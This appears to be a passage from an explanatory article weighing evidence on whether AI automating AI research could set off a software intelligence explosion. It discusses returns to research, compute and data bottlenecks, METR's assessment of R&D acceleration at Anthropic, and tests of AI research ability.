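Cunningham and colleagues give rough estimates for two of the terms. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency from past models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

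These two estimates determine how large the remaining term must be. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company's AI gains 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last. For that doubling to take no longer than the last, the 4.5 points must double the company's research effort, which gives the threshold of roughly 15 per cent per point.

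The estimate of the actual gain is based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit when engineers used AI, while Anthropic's staff have more recently reported being about four times as productive with it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

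The true figure is probably lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think that Anthropic's staff very likely did so here. Labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research.

The 15 per cent threshold is no firmer, because it depends on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the AI would need to add only about 8 per cent per point, and the reported gains would already be enough. If r is 0.83, the estimate for chess, it would need to add more than 18 per cent. The calculation shows what to measure, but it can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

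Cunningham and colleagues think that research effort is becoming more responsive to gains in capability. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were both nearly useless for research. An average can hide such a rise. If the first eight of Claude's 16 points had made staff 1.3 times as productive, and the last eight had multiplied that by 3.1, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last eight would be 15 per cent per point.

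OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company is unlikely to make that change unless it finds the work valuable. But the change also means that research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the returns to research are now below 1, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

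The response could also weaken again if some steps in building a model become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process where it can easily check its work and then has to wait for progress on the rest.

METR found a similar pattern on a small scale when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1 per cent of extra speed cost roughly $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole. But they suggest that paying for more work from the same AI may be a poor substitute for a better AI.

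### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

Jones's equation doesn't distinguish between an AI that needs less computing power, so that the same chips can run more copies of it, and one that has become able to do new kinds of work. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

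Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that can only partly replace one another. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a given amount of computing power does on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, an AI company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and its total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the long-run pace.

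The model therefore has two versions of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of work shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. The harder substitution is, the faster the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink.

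By Tadepalli's figures, the efficiency of running AI improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second (0.92 by 0.86 on a logarithmic scale) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 2.5-fold figure is also a weighted average of estimates that differ widely.

Half the weight goes to a study of the falling price of running openly available models, which suggests a 3.2-fold annual improvement after allowing for cheaper hardware. Long-run estimates are 2.7-fold a year for training language models and 2.5-fold for training vision models. The remaining estimate counts only training improvements that help models of every size, and is 9 per cent a year. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, and relying on it alone would lower them to about 0.1.

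Returns in capability seem to outrun diminishing returns by a wider margin. The length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. Tadepalli infers from the time skilled people needed for METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. At these rates, better software alone would automate about two thirds of that work each year. With a σ of 0.61, the capability returns are about 3.5.

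The 60 per cent figure rests on only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour lowers the figure to about 30 per cent and lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks, and Naam found that AI completes far shorter tasks in ordinary work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks predict. But with the 60 per cent figure, the doubling time for task lengths could rise from four months to 15 before the capability returns fell below 1.

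To see how much the uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the combinations. Capability alone was sufficient in 37 per cent, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

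A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. On this account, the falling cost of running a model of fixed ability is more informative than what the newest models can do, which gets most of the public attention.

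Tadepalli puts the returns to research close to 1, as do Cunningham and colleagues, but Tadepalli finds the loop on the threshold, while Cunningham and colleagues find it too weak. This is partly because they test different things. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI adds enough to research now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition describes where progress would eventually lead if recent trends continued, by which time AI would be doing nearly all of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still meet Tadepalli's condition in the long run.

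Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, and the need for it could make an explosion harder. The model also treats an AI that outperforms the best people at a task as merely more efficient at it. An AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue might speed up research much more than greater efficiency alone would.

The model also assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, however small, so it doesn't cover full automation. If AI could do all the tasks, the condition on capability would no longer apply, and the outcome would depend only on the efficiency returns. Tadepalli's 95 per cent range for those returns is 0.45 to 2.52.

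## Can the loop run without more computing power, experiments and data?

An AI researcher with a new idea still has to test it, usually by training one model with the idea and one without it. This takes computing power and time, and training the final model also takes data. Until now, laboratories have increased their computing power and data along with their staff. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would soar while the stock of chips stayed the same, so estimates of r based on the past could be much too high.

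### How well researchers can replace experiments

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it doesn't. Drivers and cars are complements, because a taxi company with ten cars gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. If careful thought could predict which ideas would work, AI researchers would be good substitutes for experiments.

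Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per worker. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose a laboratory's progress depends equally on research labour, L, and experimental compute, E. The standard formula is

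speed of progress = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of E × L. Experimental compute (E) and labour (L) both start at 1, then AI multiplies L while E stays at 1.

| Substitution | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with 1 million times the labour | Ceiling on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |
| Middling | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
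| Fairly poor | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| Poor | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for a software explosion. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simplest model. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research, so r times that weight has to exceed 1. Computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI, which would give labour a weight of one third and raise the threshold for r to 3, well above the estimate of 1.89 for language models.

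If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion by themselves.

An explosion in the loose sense could still happen if the ceiling is high. With a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast, at least until ideas get harder to find and progress slows.

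Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts them into ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present speed, with American manufacturing at about 6, and argues that most of these are too low for AI research, for three reasons. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold. They measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. And given time, businesses find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have most of.

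These are good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't establish the figure for AI. Forethought's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. In that range, a shortage of computing power would matter only after a lot of progress. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

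### Two opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, so they could check how the companies responded. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year and record staff numbers, pay, the cost of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

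Their basic calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that when the relative price of computing power halved, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. They shifted their spending towards the cheaper input, as we would expect if computing power could easily replace researchers.

But models were growing too, and perhaps companies bought more computing power because each useful experiment had to be larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. If chips halve in price while training runs become ten times as large, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model,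 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The basic calculation ignores the size of models. This is a serious problem, because taking size into account changed the estimate, which should have stayed about the same if size didn't matter. The estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. At that value, the formula above would still allow progress to become roughly 300 times as fast.

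The version with large experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on the same ratio, so one of the two inputs never changes in the data, which makes the estimate of zero hard to trust. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Replacing one constant ratio with another wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could make both estimates wrong.

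### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the finished model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

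Researchers removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

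Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of typical notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, gave another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct. However, their largest test model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures depend on a very long extrapolation.

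If this is right, progress with a fixed number of chips would be slower than the historical record suggests. Using an earlier version of these results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months if the runs had stayed at one small size. Even this slower progress came mostly from one invention, the transformer. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress also halves r, which would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95.

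Effects that appear only at large scale also make the shortage of experiments worse. If an idea works only in large models, researchers who test it on a small one may wrongly discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but suggest this is because companies expected to keep adding chips and so looked for algorithms suited to larger training runs. If their stock of chips were fixed, companies would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, though nobody knows how many algorithms for improving small runs there are to find. Progress on small models has been slower so far, but the people working on them have had far fewer resources than an automated laboratory would.

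The evidence could even make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that each increase in computing power may make a new set of algorithms useful. If AI took over research just after a large increase in computing power, many of those algorithms might still be unexplored.

### When better data explain the progress

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may be due to data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba's model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, which has almost the same design, because Alibaba trained it on more and much better-chosen data. AI companies also pay doctors, academics and other experts to write questions and example answers, and two of the firms that supply such data each had revenue of about $1 billion. If AI needs this much human help to learn each skill,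 adding more AI researchers might not speed up progress very much.

Millidge acknowledged that the claim rested on experience and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power. Patel and Han made a similar comparison in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, but only for pretraining, and credited data with more of the progress than model designs. Their oldest data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from the whole internet, filtered by a program that had learned to predict which pages would improve a model.

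If AI progress depends heavily on data, that makes a software explosion less likely only if AI can't improve data the way people have. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering data brings a one-off gain, but AI might be able to keep designing new practice tasks.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data will slow an explosion in two ways. Companies can now get better data from human experts, but AI that had surpassed those experts would have to create its own, for example by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers it could check. AI would also find its own inventions harder to learn. Today's models understand transformers because people have written millions of tutorials and programs about them, but a technique that AI had just invented would have none.

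Forethought argues that these handicaps would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so each step could still be shorter than the one before. For example, if successive doublings of efficiency would otherwise take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months, making each 50 per cent longer gives 9, 6.75 and 5.1 months. Forethought would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

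The argument fails if the handicap keeps growing as AI moves further beyond what people know. In this example, the acceleration would disappear if the handicap grew by a third with each doubling, and nobody has measured whether it would grow anything like that fast. A shortage of data could also delay the start of an explosion. AI companies have plenty of code to train on, but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next.

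### Training time and ways to save on experiments

Since a new model takes about three months to train, a company that needed a full training run for every improvement could make only four improvements a year. Better algorithms can shorten training, but each halving of the training time uses up one doubling of efficiency that could have made the model more capable. If the company's algorithms became eight times as efficient, it could train for three months with the effect of eight times the computing power, train for about six weeks with the effect of four times the computing power, or match its last model in 11 days.

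Companies can avoid much of the wait by reusing models they have already trained. They can give an existing model better tools, let it think for longer or add a shorter round of training. It isn't clear how far a model could improve this way before the company had to train a new one from scratch.

Experiments already use most of the computing power that laboratories devote to research and development. The share is 90 per cent at OpenAI, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Eth and Davidson's workarounds, which include running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, could therefore save a lot of computing power. AI researchers could also make the code run faster and choose better experiments, which AI already does well in some tests. Whenever algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can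 run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

These savings may not be enough if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Algorithms that let experiments use less computing power also make the largest models more capable, so a laboratory can't run any more experiments at that level than before. Whitfill and Wu show that smaller experiments wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. A laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but it gets that benefit only once. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning from ever smaller experiments.

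Forethought's best reply is that it sees no sign that algorithmic progress has slowed, as it should have if experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs were essential. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so researchers can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size than they could ten years ago. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply, because some of the measured progress may have come from the growth of the training runs.

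### Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

In reality, companies would keep buying chips during an explosion if they could get them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the supply of computing power for AI was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months.

Growth this fast may be hard to sustain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in training compute to slow by about 2029, because investment or chip factories would fall short. It estimated that AI chips took up about 15 per cent of factory capacity, so production could double fewer than three times before they filled the existing factories. Better designs could still get more computing power out of each chip. Redwood Research thought AI progress might not slow until two or three years after compute growth did.

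Data centres also need power and land. Local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Money could run out too. Cunningham and colleagues describe the worry that AI investment will "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy won't grow fast enough to pay for it. Suppose spending on AI starts at 1 per cent of world output and doubles every year, while output grows by 3 per cent a year. Spending would reach half of world output in about six years, and its growth would have to slow long before then.

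AI could postpone this limit by making the economy grow faster. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. There is little sign so far of an effect on the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

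The limits on spending matter most for the slower explosion that depends on building more chips. They would affect a software explosion mainly through timing. If AI learned to do research before growth in computing power slowed, it would start with a large stock of chips and perhaps many unexplored algorithms. If growth slowed first, companies might have to automate research with fewer chips and gain less from scaling up.

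### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. A company could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of people. It could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

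Small changes would reveal very little about σ. In the formula above, doubling labour with fixed computing power makes progress 1.46 times as fast if σ is 2 and 1.38 times as fast if it is 0.71. No survey of managers could detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, progress is about 30 times as fast if σ is 2 and about 4 times as fast if it is 0.71, and a company would almost certainly notice which had happened. Only AI could supply that much extra labour, so the most useful version of the experiment has become possible only as AI has learned to do research tasks.

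A company could also keep some teams' training runs at a fixed size for a year or two and measure whether efficiency kept improving. This would test the claim that researchers could find good algorithms for small runs if they had a reason to look. Testing improvements at several sizes would show which depend on scale. But the only sure way to know whether an improvement works in the largest models is to train one with it, and few organisations can afford that.

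## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the experiments that would properly measure the feedback loop can happen only inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to measuring it. METR concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping to build them. If so, AI is already speeding up its own development, though perhaps not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

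### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the report beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, although Salvaggio described the report as commissioned. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have access to everything in Anthropic's internal systems or unrestricted use of its unreleased models.

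The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

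The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its index figures implied that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast since Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier, and one very good model can greatly change such a short trend.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-off jump in progress at Mythos, because they continue the faster trend. The public models alone could fit such a jump, with progress otherwise at the old rate. Adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with a Haiku model, to 1.9. This makes a one-off jump less likely, although outsiders can't test the unreleased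 models, which matter most to the argument.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow start by Anthropic could also explain part of the gap. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the industry-wide baseline already includes that faster growth. If Anthropic got the same benefit later, as nostalgebraist suggests, its baseline was unusually slow and part of the 1.9 reflects Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry.

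METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

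Most of the reasons for the 80 per cent are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of this too.

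Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the most important question here. There are some good reasons to do so. METR disclosed the redactions and listed ways it could be wrong, and a colleague checked the work of a team member who turned out to have received (and declined) a job offer from Anthropic. But the secret evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic published it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

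### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets this threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the reason.

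In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. The company was less definite in a private version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

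METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so there is little point in arguing about the exact date. It matters more that the public report made the acceleration seem smaller, and Anthropic surer of it, than the private version suggested.

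Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement. On 10 November, the company said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

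### Code, supervision and staff surveys

Other figures from Anthropic suggest much larger gains. The best known is an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. But staff have no obvious motive to pad their code, since Anthropic says it does not reward them for writing more lines.

The company also reports that the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months. This is a more relevant measure because it covers research and not just code. But AI has probably taken over the easiest work first, and if that work used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time, handing it over completely would let them do only about 1.35 times as much as before.

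In July, METR (2026) noted that surveyed staff at Anthropic had estimated a productivity gain of around 4x from Mythos Preview, while respondents to a METR survey had estimated a gain of around 2x from AI. The reports on both surveys include strong warnings to treat the results with caution. In the Anthropic survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software that directs it.

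Small surveys like this can easily mislead. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

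People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those models were much weaker than today's. Experiments of this kind can now underestimate the benefit of AI, because they randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it, and developers may hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In an update on a later study, METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

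### Why a large gain in coding can be a small gain in research

A speedup in coding can produce a smaller speedup in AI progress, because coding is only part of what researchers do. Improving AI software also takes computing power for experiments, and better models come from larger training runs as well as better software.

The table follows three speed-ups through these steps. It assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that software provides half of overall progress, with training compute growing as before. For the middle step it uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) adopts in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

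speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

| | Coding 8 times as fast | Instant coding | All research labour 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by researchers | 1.8 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| Speed of software progress | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Speed of overall progress | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

So even instant coding would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help with most of the other work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

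The amount of code is also evidence about these bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of engineers' time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The amount at Anthropic rose eightfold, so the bottleneck can't be that strict. Engineers may be using code to replace other work, for example by building and testing ideas that they would once have discussed and dropped. If they found good ideas no more often than before, this would help less than the eightfold figure suggests. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

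Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. If the pace of overall progress doubled while training compute grew as before, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour is the square of the gain in software, so researchers would be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

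Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because staff estimates have been unreliable. The calculation also depends heavily on its inputs. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the formula in the table implies that AI makes researchers about five times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure for all developers, and AI caused half of the increase, the formula implies that AI makes researchers less than twice as fast. Eightfold faster coding could produce nearly all of that smaller gain by itself. METR's central estimates therefore imply that AI is already doing much more for Anthropic's researchers than writing their code, but under the lowest plausible estimates it might not be.

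Tadepalli gives a reason to lower AI's share. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 per cent of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale, by Greenblatt's formula. If that combined effect is what METR credited to AI, AI's own share falls from 80 per cent to 44 per cent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. How much computing power Anthropic could add for experiments depends on how many chips it could get.

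Whether this correction matters depends on the kind of explosion. A company that keeps buying chips gets the whole benefit, and AI reasonably deserves some credit for making them worth buying. In a software explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so only the part of the benefit that comes from labour could happen again.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks saturate, and companies can train their models to score well on them. Pretraining loss does not saturate and is less vulnerable to such targeted training. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were guessing between two equally likely ones.

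In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss on its own code. METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

This is surprising because standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, suggest a slowdown. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the loss that a better model could still avoid. The first increase lowers this avoidable loss from 1 to 0.9, the second to 0.81 and the third to 0.73. If compute grows at a steady rate, each year's improvement is a little smaller than the last.

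The sevenfold figure is not comparable with the 1.9 for Anthropic, because the first is based on loss and the second on a capability index. It is also much more likely to reflect a change in the relationship between compute and loss, perhaps through a new training method or data that more closely resemble OpenAI's code, than the same process running seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, under the old scaling law it would now have to grow by at least 5⁷, or nearly 80,000-fold, a year.

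The record is good evidence that pretraining has recently improved very quickly at a second company. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because a new method lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or an AI found it. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

### Three tests of AI as a researcher

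Researchers have also directly tested whether AI can do the parts of research other than coding. *TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested how well models choose experiments. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, gave agents whole research questions to work on.

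| Test | What the AI had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments | The best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute |
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments | A recent human method that the models had not seen | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent |
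| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer two unpublished research questions | The judgement of the original authors | The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results |

Timing may partly explain why these results seem to contradict each other. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model in December would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, and models would have overtaken those attempts around June. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found fell short.

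But the tests also measure different skills. In *TasteVal*, somebody had already chosen a worthwhile problem, and the AI had to decide what to try next. Such decisions are a large part of everyday research, and they matter especially for a software explosion, where better choices would get more out of a fixed supply of experimental compute. Epoch AI's test required a new idea. Repeating it with newer models is difficult because they may have read about the human method. Two newer models had read about it, and they did better but still did not fully solve the task.

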